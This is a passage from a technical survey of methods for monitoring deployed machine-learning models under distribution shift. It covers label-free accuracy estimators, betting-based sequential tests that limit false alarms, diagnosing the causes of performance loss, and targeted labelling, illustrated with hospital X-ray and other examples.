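The transport method relies on stable class proportions instead of the detector's confidence. If the share of targets falls from 50% to 10%, a detector that correctly labels 90 echoes as clutter still gets an estimated failure rate of 41%. Conversely, if the detector mistakes 20 targets for clutter and 20 clutter echoes for targets, the proportions match, and the estimate is 5% when the true rate is 40%. Zang and colleagues assumed stable proportions and didn't vary them in their experiments, so the small errors apply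 to the setting that suits the method best. Class proportions do change in a hospital during an outbreak or a bank facing a wave of fraud.

### Learned evaluators

An operator can use datasets with known accuracy at various distances from the training data to learn how accuracy falls as inputs change, rather than deriving a formula. If a model scored 90% at distance 1 and 80% at distance 3, a straight line would predict 85% at distance 2.

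Pham and colleagues trained such an evaluator for two tasks, classifying images and translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They generated 2.5 million synthetic images and 3.4 million synthetic questions, at an estimated cost of about $950, and drew 30,000 test sets of 10,000 examples each. For each set, they computed three distances to the model's training data. One compares the means and covariances of the embeddings, another is the Mahalanobis distance between embeddings, and the third is a transport distance. They then trained a small neural network to predict a model's accuracy from these distances.

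Models lose accuracy at different rates, so the network also receives a short list of numbers describing the model under evaluation. For a new model, the researchers run it on some of the labelled synthetic sets and adjust only these numbers, which takes one to two minutes. They had access only to the text outputs of five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, so they computed the distances for these with a separate embedding model. The estimates were off by 4.7 points, compared with 10.9 for the next best method.

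A simpler baseline for the learned estimator averages the new model's accuracy on the closest labelled datasets, much like the neighbour estimate for a single input. It was off by about 10 points on both tasks. The table compares the estimators across the three studies, with all errors in percentage points.

| Estimator | Small photographs and skin lesions (Li and colleagues) | Radar, two classes (Zang and colleagues) | Questions to SQL (Pham and colleagues) | Images (Pham and colleagues) |
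|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | – | 32.2 | – | – |
| Difference of confidences | 10.4 | 31.5 | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| Thresholded confidence | 4.4 | 27.1 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| Thresholded confidence, class-wise | 3.5 | – | – | – |
| Agreement among extra models | – | – | – | 10.1 |
| Optimal transport | – | 3.8 | – | – |
| Optimal transport with threshold | – | 2.2 | – | – |
| Learned evaluator | – | – | 3.7 | 3.8 |

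The error of thresholded confidence ranges from 4 to 27 points, depending on the data, so a method's published error is a poor guide to its error on another stream. In each study, the researchers' own method performed best, on data that suited its assumptions. Even the lowest errors are at least 2 points, the hospital's tolerance, so none of these methods could reliably distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one when the rise in the failure rate is close to that limit.

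The learned evaluator also depends on labels more than its description suggests. Building it requires labelled datasets that resemble future shifts, and each new model has to run on some of them. Most of the other estimators in the table didn't use such datasets. The evaluator also can't identify the kind of shift from a few distances. If noisy images and images of a new disease lie equally far from the training data, it predicts the same accuracy for both.

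### A bound on the deployment error

All these estimates can be too low. A guaranteed upper limit would be more reassuring, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derived the best-known one in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For classifiers with two possible answers, they show that

$$R' \le R + \Delta + \lambda,$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are the error rates on the reference data and in deployment. The other two terms refer to all the classifiers that the chosen type of model can represent. $\Delta$ is a distance between the old and new inputs. For each pair of classifiers, take how often the two disagree on the old inputs and how often on the new ones. $\Delta$ is the largest difference that any pair shows. (The paper writes it as half of a quantity called the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence.) The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of reference error and deployment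 error that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The deployed model can be wrong on a new input only if $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $R'$ is at most the deployment error of $h^*$ plus their disagreement rate on new inputs. By the definition of $\Delta$, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old inputs by at most $\Delta$. They can disagree on an old input only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on old inputs is at most $R$ plus the reference error of $h^*$. The two errors of $h^*$ sum to $\lambda$, so combining these inequalities gives $R' \le R + \Delta + \lambda$.

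In the scanner example, a flexible type of network can represent two classifiers that agree on every image from A and disagree on every image from B. Their disagreement rate rises from 10% to 40%, so $\Delta$ is 30 points. The bound is then at least 3.8% + 30% = 33.8%, although the true failure rate is 9.2%. If the deployed model classified B's images as accurately as A's, its failure rate would stay at 2%, but the bound would still be at least 32%. The bound is this high because $\Delta$ is set by the worst possible pair of classifiers, and the deployed model is usually far from the worst case.

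More flexible models make the problem worse. Suppose a software update puts a small date stamp in the corner of every new X-ray. A large network can represent two classifiers that disagree exactly when the stamp is present. $\Delta$ is then 100 points, and the bound exceeds 100% even if the stamp doesn't affect any diagnosis.

An operator can approximate $\Delta$ without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from deployment, and leaving it out can make the bound false. When the radiologists adopted a new criterion for a positive reading, the images stayed the same, so $\Delta$ did not change. The new criterion affected only $\lambda$, because no classifier can satisfy both criteria on an image where they disagree.

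Adapting a model to new data carries a related risk. Researchers can train the network to give old and new inputs similar embeddings, which reduces $\Delta$ for any classifier that uses those embeddings. But if the embeddings lose the difference between sick and healthy patients along with the difference between scanners, $\lambda$ rises, and nobody will notice without new labels.

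## Watching a stream while limiting false alarms

Suppose the hospital tests every day whether its X-rays have changed, with a 5% false alarm rate for each test. If nothing changes for 30 days and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably stop responding to alarms.

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 30 tests would have a false alarm rate of 0.17%. But the operator has to know the number of tests in advance, and a monitor may run for years. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) add that the correction is too strict when the tests depend on each other, as they do when each test reuses earlier cases. They want a monitor whose probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit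 $\delta$, however often the operator checks it.

A low limit on false alarms lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of cases between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm.

### Testing by betting

A monitor can work like a gambler who bets on each case that the model has become worse. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and the operator sets the odds so that this wealth can't grow on average while the failure rate stays at its nominal level, the one measured before deployment. If the wealth grows large anyway, the failure rate has probably risen.

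Suppose the nominal error rate is 5%. Each error multiplies the wealth by 2.9, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. If the actual error rate is also 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. If it is 15%, the average factor is 1.2.

The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. To see why this limits false alarms, suppose the gambler stops playing at that point. In a fair game, the average final wealth can't exceed 1, so at most one gambler in 20 can ever reach 20. The lifetime probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. Mathematicians call the wealth in a fair game a martingale, and the general rule is Ville's inequality:

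$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

The operator can check the wealth after every label without weakening this limit. Three errors in a row at the start would raise the wealth to 24 and trigger an alarm, but with a failure rate of 5% this happens in only about one in 8,000 streams.

At a true failure rate of 15%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.15 ln 2.9 + 0.85 ln 0.9, or 0.070 per label. It must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, to trigger the alarm, which gives an estimated average of 43 labels. The exact average is closer to 48 because the last error usually takes the wealth past 20.

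These odds work best for detecting a large rise in errors. If the true error rate is only 8%, the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. A more cautious bet, with factors of 1.6 and 0.968, would detect the rise to 8% after about 370 labels. Operators rarely know the size of a shift in advance, so monitors often split the wealth across several bets.

A shift that starts late is also harder to detect. After 100 labels at the nominal rate, the wealth has typically fallen to about 0.01. If the failure rate then rises to 15%, the alarm takes about 110 further labels instead of 43. One remedy, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, starts a new gambler with every label and adds up their wealth. While nothing has changed, the total grows by only 1 per label on average, so an alarm set at 20,000 will produce false alarms at least 20,000 labels apart on average. The operator gives up the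 lifetime guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually happen. For a hospital that labels 1,000 X-rays a month, 20,000 labels take 20 months. For the intensive-care score that Kopanitsa studied, with about 2,000 predictions a day, it would be ten days.

### A monitor with labels and a tolerance

The nominal failure rate in the betting example was known exactly, but in practice the operator estimates it from a limited number of reference cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore calculate an upper limit $U$ on the failure rate in the reference data and a lower limit $L_t$ on the average failure rate since deployment, and raise an alarm when

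$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerated increase. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that contain the true value at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. One way to build it is to run a separate gambler against every possible failure rate and rule out a rate once its gambler becomes rich enough. The risks that the two limits are wrong add up to $\delta$, which bounds the lifetime probability of a false alarm.

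This guarantee holds for covariate shift, label shift and concept shift alike. The monitor needs a measure of error with a fixed maximum and labels from deployment, which may arrive late or in batches. The cases must be independent of each other.

Uncertainty in the reference data can raise the alarm threshold enough to hide a real increase in failures. If the hospital found 38 errors in 1,000 reference images, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general bound, gives an upper limit of 8.1% on the error rate when the operator allows a 2.5% risk that the true rate is higher. With a tolerance of 2 points, the threshold is 10.1%. If scanner B's growing share then pushes the failure rate to 9.2%, the increase would not justify an alarm, however many labels arrive. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 5.2% and a threshold of 7.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise recommend tighter bounds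 that take account of how little the errors vary.

Averaging over the whole deployment also delays alarms. If the hospital has already labelled 10,000 images at a failure rate of 3.8%, and the rate then jumps to 9.2%, the average since deployment doesn't pass 5.8% until the hospital has labelled about 5,900 more images. Operators can avoid this by starting new tests regularly. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) instead compare an estimate built forward from the start of monitoring with one built backward from the latest case. They show that the expected delay is shorter when the model's loss increases more.

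### Adapting to mild covariate shift

Alarms about harmless covariate shifts waste time, so the betting monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when it can't. The monitor is for models that report a range of plausible answers, such as an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

The monitor ranks each new error among the errors on the reference cases. If 4 of 99 reference cases have larger errors than the new case, its p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05. When nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A gambler who expects unusually large errors can multiply their wealth by $1.5 - p$ after each case, a factor that averages 1 in an unchanged stream. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies the wealth by 1.46, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

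A second betting test examines only the inputs, using their distance to the nearest reference cases. When it detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate importance weights and recalculates the p-values with them. If the weighted p-values remain evenly spread, the wealth stays low and the intervals adjust to the new inputs. If they don't, either the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the new inputs are too different from the reference data for weighting to work.

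WATCH limits the probability that it ever raises a false alarm, as long as the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels is stable. It needs the label of every case. In a later version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem behind the guarantee by adding the condition that a shift may depend on which cases came earlier but not on their order.

In one test, the researchers gave a neural network data from a US survey of medical expenses and introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The intervals still contained at least 90% of the true values. An ordinary betting test raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted and raised none. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm when a mild alteration affected fewer than half of the images, but it did when a severe one affected 70%.

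The researchers also measured detection delay under harmful concept shift, using monitors based on Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for comparison. They set the lifetime false alarm probability at 1%. In a separate comparison, they used monitors that restart, with an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. The table gives the average delay in labelled cases.

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime limit | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
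|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the lifetime limit. With restarting monitors, its advantage was clear only on the superconductor data, although the researchers describe it as significantly faster overall. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the intervals miss the true value more often, whereas WATCH tests for any change in the pattern of errors, however small.

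WATCH's adaptation can be a drawback for a hospital that cares about the overall failure rate. When scanner B's share of images rises from 10% to 40%, the classifier's error rate on each scanner's images still matches the reference data. Once WATCH has adapted to the new mix, the shift should not trigger an alarm, even though the overall failure rate has risen from 3.8% to 9.2%. Its wider ranges of answers would warn the radiologist about individual images from B, but the hospital would still need a separate monitor for the failure rate.

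### Correcting cheap predictions with a few labels

Both monitors can use only labelled cases to detect a rise in errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add unlabelled inputs, for which a second model guesses the missing labels. In their experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. They estimate the failure rate as

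$$\hat R = \eta\,\hat R_{\text{guess, unlabelled}} + \left(\hat R_{\text{true, labelled}} - \eta\,\hat R_{\text{guess, labelled}}\right),$$

where $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the guessed labels imply a failure rate of 12% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled cases, the guesses imply 11%, but the true rate is 9%. The guesses therefore overstate failures by 2 points, and the corrected estimate is 10%.

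The estimate is correct on average even if the second model guesses badly, so the monitor can offer the same lifetime guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas's without assumptions about the guesses. But bad guesses make it slower. With $\eta = 1$ and guesses that imply roughly the right overall failure rate, the estimate is less noisy than one from the labels alone only if the correlation between guessed and true failures exceeds about 0.53. The method adjusts $\eta$ using past data to reduce this risk. The correction can also push single estimates below 0 or above 1, so the confidence limits have to allow for a wider range, which loses some of the gain.

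In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to an image classifier's input photographs. The failure rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm.

They also monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, on benchmark questions that became harder from step 200. The failure rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the guesses and 530 without them. A stronger guessing model led to an earlier alarm, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with about 509 with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

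Using 30 to 40 fewer labels is a modest improvement, since the operator had already collected several hundred by the time of the alarm. These monitors also had a lenient limit, allowing a 25% chance of a false alarm over their lifetime, and a 5% limit would have made them slower to raise an alarm. In repeated runs of the question-answering task without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

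### Predicted errors in place of labels

A bank that waits years to learn whether borrowers repay may have no recent labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on labelled reference cases to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input, then use these predictions in place of the missing labels.

These predictions are crude. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments with tabular data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The monitor therefore counts the inputs whose predicted error exceeds a threshold instead of averaging the predicted errors. This requires only that the second model rank most cases in the right order. The researchers use labelled cases to choose a threshold that flags as many high-error cases as possible while at most 20% of the flags are wrong.

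Suppose the second model flags 10% of the reference inputs, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 25% of new inputs, the monitor subtracts the 2% and estimates that 23% of the new inputs are correctly flagged as having high errors. It compares this with the original 8%, using a confidence sequence to allow for sampling error, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds the tolerance.

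The lifetime guarantee holds only if wrongly flagged inputs are no more common in deployment than in the reference data. Amoukou and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that a large increase would require a shift aimed specifically at these rare inputs. If flagged inputs go from 10% to 25% of the total and a fifth of the flags are still wrong, wrong flags increase from 2% to 5%. The alarm is still justified, because correct flags have also increased, from 8% to 20%. But if the hospital buys a scanner C whose images the second model rates as difficult, although the classifier classifies them accurately, most of the new flags would be wrong and the alarm would be false.

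The researchers created thousands of artificial shifts by leaving certain groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

Real differences between places and years were harder to detect. The researchers trained a separate model for each US state and Puerto Rico to predict from 2014 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied each model to the other places over five years. The change came at input 3,300, and the alarm came 427 inputs later on average. But the monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, and the version based on average predicted error detected 1%.

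Only 1.9% of the monitor's alarms in the census test were false. That share depends partly on how many of the shifts were harmful, so it isn't the lifetime probability of a false alarm. The researchers counted any shift that increased error as harmful, so there were probably few harmless shifts that could have triggered a false alarm.

### Disagreement among models that fit the reference data

Models that fit the same reference data about equally well tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this tendency in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* to build D3M, a monitor that needs neither new labels nor access to the training data during deployment.

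D3M trains the deployed model so that its last layer produces a probability distribution over outputs. For each batch of inputs, it draws many sets of answers from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It does the same beforehand for many batches of reference inputs. In the main experiments, it raised an alarm when a new batch's disagreement rate was higher than those of 90% of the reference batches, so a batch of unchanged inputs had about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

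With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected 69% of harmful shifts in heart disease records from different hospitals, 74% in a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 99% in tissue slides from different hospitals. The results on the heart data varied widely between runs. With batches of 20, the detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. They first trained the model on records from before 2018, and its performance hardly changed on records from later half-years. D3M raised few alarms at a false alarm rate of 5% per check. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages, the model's performance fell, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives.

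Under certain assumptions about the shift, D3M provably detects harmful shifts without flagging harmless ones. But the stated false alarm rate applies to one batch at a time. With 30 independent batches and a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%.

The paper reports detection rates per batch but not delays, which can be estimated roughly. On the new CIFAR-10 photographs, D3M detected the shift in 40% of batches of 10 and 74% of batches of 50. If batches are independent, the average delay is 10/0.40 = 25 inputs for the smaller batches and 50/0.74 = 68 for the larger ones. The smaller batches appear to detect the shift sooner, but they produce about ten false alarms per 1,000 unchanged inputs, compared with about two for the larger ones. An operator could instead convert each batch's disagreement into a p-value and bet on it, as WATCH does with errors. This would limit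 false alarms over the monitor's lifetime while the input distribution stays the same, but not under harmless shifts.

### Using these tests in hospitals

Dolin and colleagues want formal tests to replace manual checks because a failing model may already have harmed patients by the time clinicians notice. A test with stated error rates is reproducible, so a regulator can check the evidence. The FDA's guidance on medical software also emphasises statistically valid monitoring during use.

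These are good reasons for formal testing, but the two-sample tests that Dolin and colleagues recommend limit false alarms only for a single test. A hospital that ran one every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift. If formal tests are used because their error rate is known, that rate should cover the whole period of use. Betting tests and confidence sequences provide this.

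Dolin and colleagues reject betting tests based on p-values, like WATCH's, partly because ordinary versions assume that the order of the cases carries no information. In hospitals, cases from the same patient, site or period are often related. This serious problem also affects simpler betting tests. Suppose every patient has two X-rays, and the classifier gets either both right or both wrong. Each patient's results multiply the wealth by 8.41 (2.9²) if both are wrong, or by 0.81 (0.9²) if both are right. At the nominal failure rate of 5%, the average factor is 1.19, so the wealth grows on average even though the classifier is no worse than before, and the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds. The hospital can fix this by betting only once per patient, but links between patients, such as a faulty scanner setting that affects a whole morning's images, are harder to remove.

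Their other objection is that these tests react only after performance has declined, which is true of any monitor that relies on observed errors. A test on inputs can react sooner, but it will also react to many harmless changes.

Labelling is the largest practical cost. Suppose the hospital has radiologists check 100 randomly chosen images a month at €20 each. With the bets described earlier, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 15% takes about two weeks and €860, while detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes nearly four months and €7,400. When labels arrive slowly, as they did for the outpatient diagnostic aid that Kopanitsa followed, the delay adds to these detection times.

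Detection takes even longer if the hospital monitors groups of patients separately, as Dolin and colleagues recommend. If it monitors ten groups and wants to keep the overall lifetime risk of a false alarm at 5%, each group's wealth has to reach 200 instead of 20. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in one group takes about 76 of its labels. If each group supplies ten of the 100 monthly labels, the alarm comes after more than seven months. For an earlier alarm, the hospital has to label more cases from that group or accept more false alarms.

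## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding what to label

After an alarm, the hospital knows that its classifier's error rate or its X-rays have changed, but not why. If it now sees different patients or uses scanner B more, it can often adapt the model with data it already has. If a software fault is corrupting the inputs, an engineer has to repair it, and retraining on the corrupted data would build the fault into the model. If the correct answers have changed, the hospital needs new labels. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues at NIST that organisations often have no clear plan for responding when a monitor detects an anomaly.

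### A changed population or a broken pipeline

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will cancel. If recorded listening time falls, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the pipeline, the software that assembles the model's inputs, may have failed to match subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but the fault doesn't affect how many people cancel.

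In the recorded data, the fault looks like concept shift. Subscribers with a recorded listening time of zero used to be mostly inactive, and many of them cancelled. Now active subscribers who will probably stay also have a recorded time of zero.

Methods that estimate performance without new labels usually assume that a shift has one kind of cause. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of subscribers changed. The version of optimal transport in this study assumes that only the recorded values changed, so it carries old labels over to similar new inputs. The table shows how far each estimate of the F1 score was from the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

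| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, an operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately on old labelled cases. They identify faults from the pipeline's records of its own work, such as whether a lookup succeeded, how old a stored value is, or which software version ran. Suppose these records show that age is missing for 60% of recent subscribers and that the pipeline enters 33 instead. The operator replaces the age with 33 in 60% of the old cases, then reweights those cases to match the current mix of subscribers, using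 only inputs that the fault didn't affect. The operator can then estimate current performance by running the model on the altered cases and comparing its answers with the old labels. Repeating the test with the correct ages shows how much a repair would help.

The operator has to reproduce both changes because how much a repair helps depends on the current mix of images. Suppose the X-ray classifier also uses the patient's age, and a missing age raises the error rate from 2% to 4% on scanner A's images and from 20% to 25% on B's. If half of the ages are missing, restoring them lowers the overall error rate by about 1.2 percentage points when B supplies 10% of the images, and by 1.6 points when it supplies 40%.

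The researchers tested the method on 15 datasets with simulated faults. When fields were missing from the subscriber data, its estimate of F1 was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The method had the lowest error in most comparisons, but for loan defaults with missing fields, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

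They also followed the cancellation model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults, while labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6, profile lookups failed for many subscribers, but repairing them would have helped little. A changed code for payment methods did more damage. In week 9, the method correctly identified fixing the currency units as the most valuable repair, but a version that ignored the change in subscribers estimated that this repair would make the model slightly worse. By week 12, the listening data were badly out of date, yet updating them would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more cancellations.

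The method failed to detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The simulated faults didn't cause this fall, and the researchers don't know what did. In most of their experiments, they gave the method a list of the faults present. In a real incident, engineers would have to identify the faults first, and the estimates got worse when four faults occurred at once and not all of them were identified.

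### Splitting a measured loss

When new labels arrive, the operator can measure the loss of performance and split it by cause. The earlier two-sum formula does this, but it needs the old local error for every kind of new input, and the hospital has none for a scanner C. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by comparing old and new errors only on a shared distribution, which favours inputs that are common in both streams:

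$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,p'(x)}{p(x)+p'(x)}.$$

The change in the failure rate then has three parts:

$$R'-R = \underbrace{\sum_x (s(x)-p(x))\,e(x)}_{\text{more hard cases}} + \underbrace{\sum_x s(x)\,(e'(x)-e(x))}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\sum_x (p'(x)-s(x))\,e'(x)}_{\text{new cases}}.$$

The operator estimates them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two windows are the same size, each old case gets a weight equal to its probability of being new, and each new case gets a weight equal to its probability of being old. An old image from B therefore gets a weight of 0.8, and an old image from A gets 0.4. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these weights can't exceed 1, so a few rare cases are less likely to dominate the result.

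When B's share rose to 40% and the radiologists adopted their new criterion, the failure rate went from 3.8% to 13.2%. The three-part split assigns 1.5 of these 9.4 points to more hard cases, 1.8 to the changed relation and 6.1 to new cases. The two-sum formula assigned 4 points to the new criterion. The results differ because B makes up only 18% of the shared distribution, so the split counts most of the criterion's effect under new cases. An operator who took 1.8 points as the full effect of the new criterion would underestimate it by more than half.

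The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education, which differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, and the split attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained the model using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

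In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to all ages. They attributed most of the accuracy loss to new cases, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, a larger part of the loss came from an increase in hard cases, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers created these shifts themselves, so they knew which remedy should work. A real operator would still have to guess that education was the missing variable.

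On satellite images, the split also showed a known risk of training a model to give old and new inputs similar embeddings. This training reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation between embeddings and labels, and the adapted model did no better on the new images than an ordinary one.

A later method, in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), gives confidence intervals without requiring detailed knowledge of how the variables affect each other. But it assumes that old and new inputs cover the same range, so it couldn't handle images from scanner C.

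### Finding the groups that got worse

A small average loss can hide a large one in a particular group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a set of tests for finding such groups. The operator chooses the smallest group worth investigating and the largest acceptable loss. SHIFT uses part of the data to look for a group that exceeds this loss and the rest to test whether the loss is real, because using the same data for both would make many chance differences look like real losses. SHIFT tests separately for changed inputs and for a changed relation between inputs and labels.

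If SHIFT finds such a group, it checks which variables could explain the loss. It keeps a variable as a candidate unless the data contradict that explanation. With little data, it can rule out few variables, so the list may include many that have nothing to do with the problem, and an expert has to check it.

Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from a university hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT identified the number of earlier emergency visits as the leading candidate for both a change in the inputs and a change in their relation to readmission. This pattern can mean that a variable's definition has changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted the number of visits differently. After they corrected this, SHIFT no longer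 found a significant loss of accuracy from changed inputs.

In a second case, a model of public health insurance coverage trained on data from Nebraska was applied to Louisiana. SHIFT identified demographic variables and a group that made up about half of the new data. Updating the model only for that group raised the overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.73. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

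### What a few labels can settle

The readmission study had labels for more than 6,500 patients at the new hospital. An operator with only an alarm can answer a narrower question with far fewer labels. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the error rate on scanner B's images is still 20%. Among 100 labelled images from B, it should find about 20 errors if the rate is unchanged and 35 if it has risen to 35%. If the hospital treats 28 or more errors as evidence of a rise, the risk of a false alarm is about 3% and the chance of detecting a rise to 35% is 94%.

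At €20 per reading, the 100 labels cost €2,000. B supplies 40% of the stream, so a uniform sample would need 250 images to include 100 from B, and would cost €5,000.

The targeted sample doesn't directly give the overall error rate. If B's error rate is 35% and A's is still 2%, the overall rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 35% = 15.2%. The hospital needs some labelled images from A to check that A's error rate hasn't changed too.

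Targeting also helps less with estimating the overall error rate. If the error rates are still 2% and 20%, a uniform sample of 100 images gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The best division, with about two-thirds of the labels on B, lowers it to 2.4. Operators can also choose individual inputs to label, provided they correct for the choice, as with selective labels. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine this correction with another model's predictions to reduce the noise in the estimate (*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*). In their tests on tables and images, this gave better estimates than existing methods.

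Finding 35 errors on B's images would show that the local error has risen, but not why. The hospital can first run the classifier again on stored images from B. If its answers have changed, someone has probably changed the model. Radiologists can also reread some old images without seeing the earlier readings. If the new readings differ from the earlier ones more often than radiologists normally disagree, the criterion has probably changed. If both checks find nothing, the new images probably differ from the old ones in some way that the scanner's name doesn't capture, such as a new exposure setting.

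### Spending labels on a decision

Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether a replacement model would be better. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) recommends labelling only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so a label can't show which model is better. According to the paper, the models agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs under realistic updates.

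Suppose a hospital's old and new X-ray classifiers agree on 95% of images. The hospital labels 100 of the images on which they disagree, and finds that the new classifier is right on 60 and the old one on the other 40. Switching to the new classifier would therefore lower the failure rate by an estimated 5% × (60% − 40%) = 1 percentage point. If the hospital chose images uniformly at random instead, it would have to label about 2,000 to include 100 disagreements. But the 100 labels don't show how often both classifiers are wrong, so the hospital still wouldn't know the failure rate of either.

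*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to temporary adjustments of a deployed model. Its controller, PORTAL, compares several versions of the model on each batch of inputs. It requests labels where their outputs differ, and stops when more labels can't change which version it chooses or aren't worth their cost.

In one test on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, applying an adjustment to every batch lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. When the researchers labeled three targeted images per batch and used those labels to decide whether to apply the adjustment, accuracy on the remaining images rose by 1.8 points. Labeling three random images per batch gave a gain of 0.9 points. Using labels this way adds little when an adjustment helps almost everywhere. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, one fixed adjustment reached 79.7% accuracy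 without any labels, while PORTAL reached 79.3% with about 600.

The researchers also show that collecting more labels can make a wrong choice more likely if the labelled inputs are unrepresentative. Suppose a new model is 2 points more accurate than the old one overall, but 1 point less accurate on the kind of inputs the operator labels. If the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 50 points per label, the operator rejects the better model 58% of the time with 100 labels and 84% of the time with 2,500.

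*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a single system for diagnosis, labelling and response. The system uses unlabelled inputs to estimate which type of drift is likely, and labels for a few randomly chosen inputs to put an upper bound on the current risk. It then selects a response within a fixed budget. In the paper's simulations of incoming data, it had fewer safety violations and recovered faster than systems that only raised alarms or retrained on a schedule.

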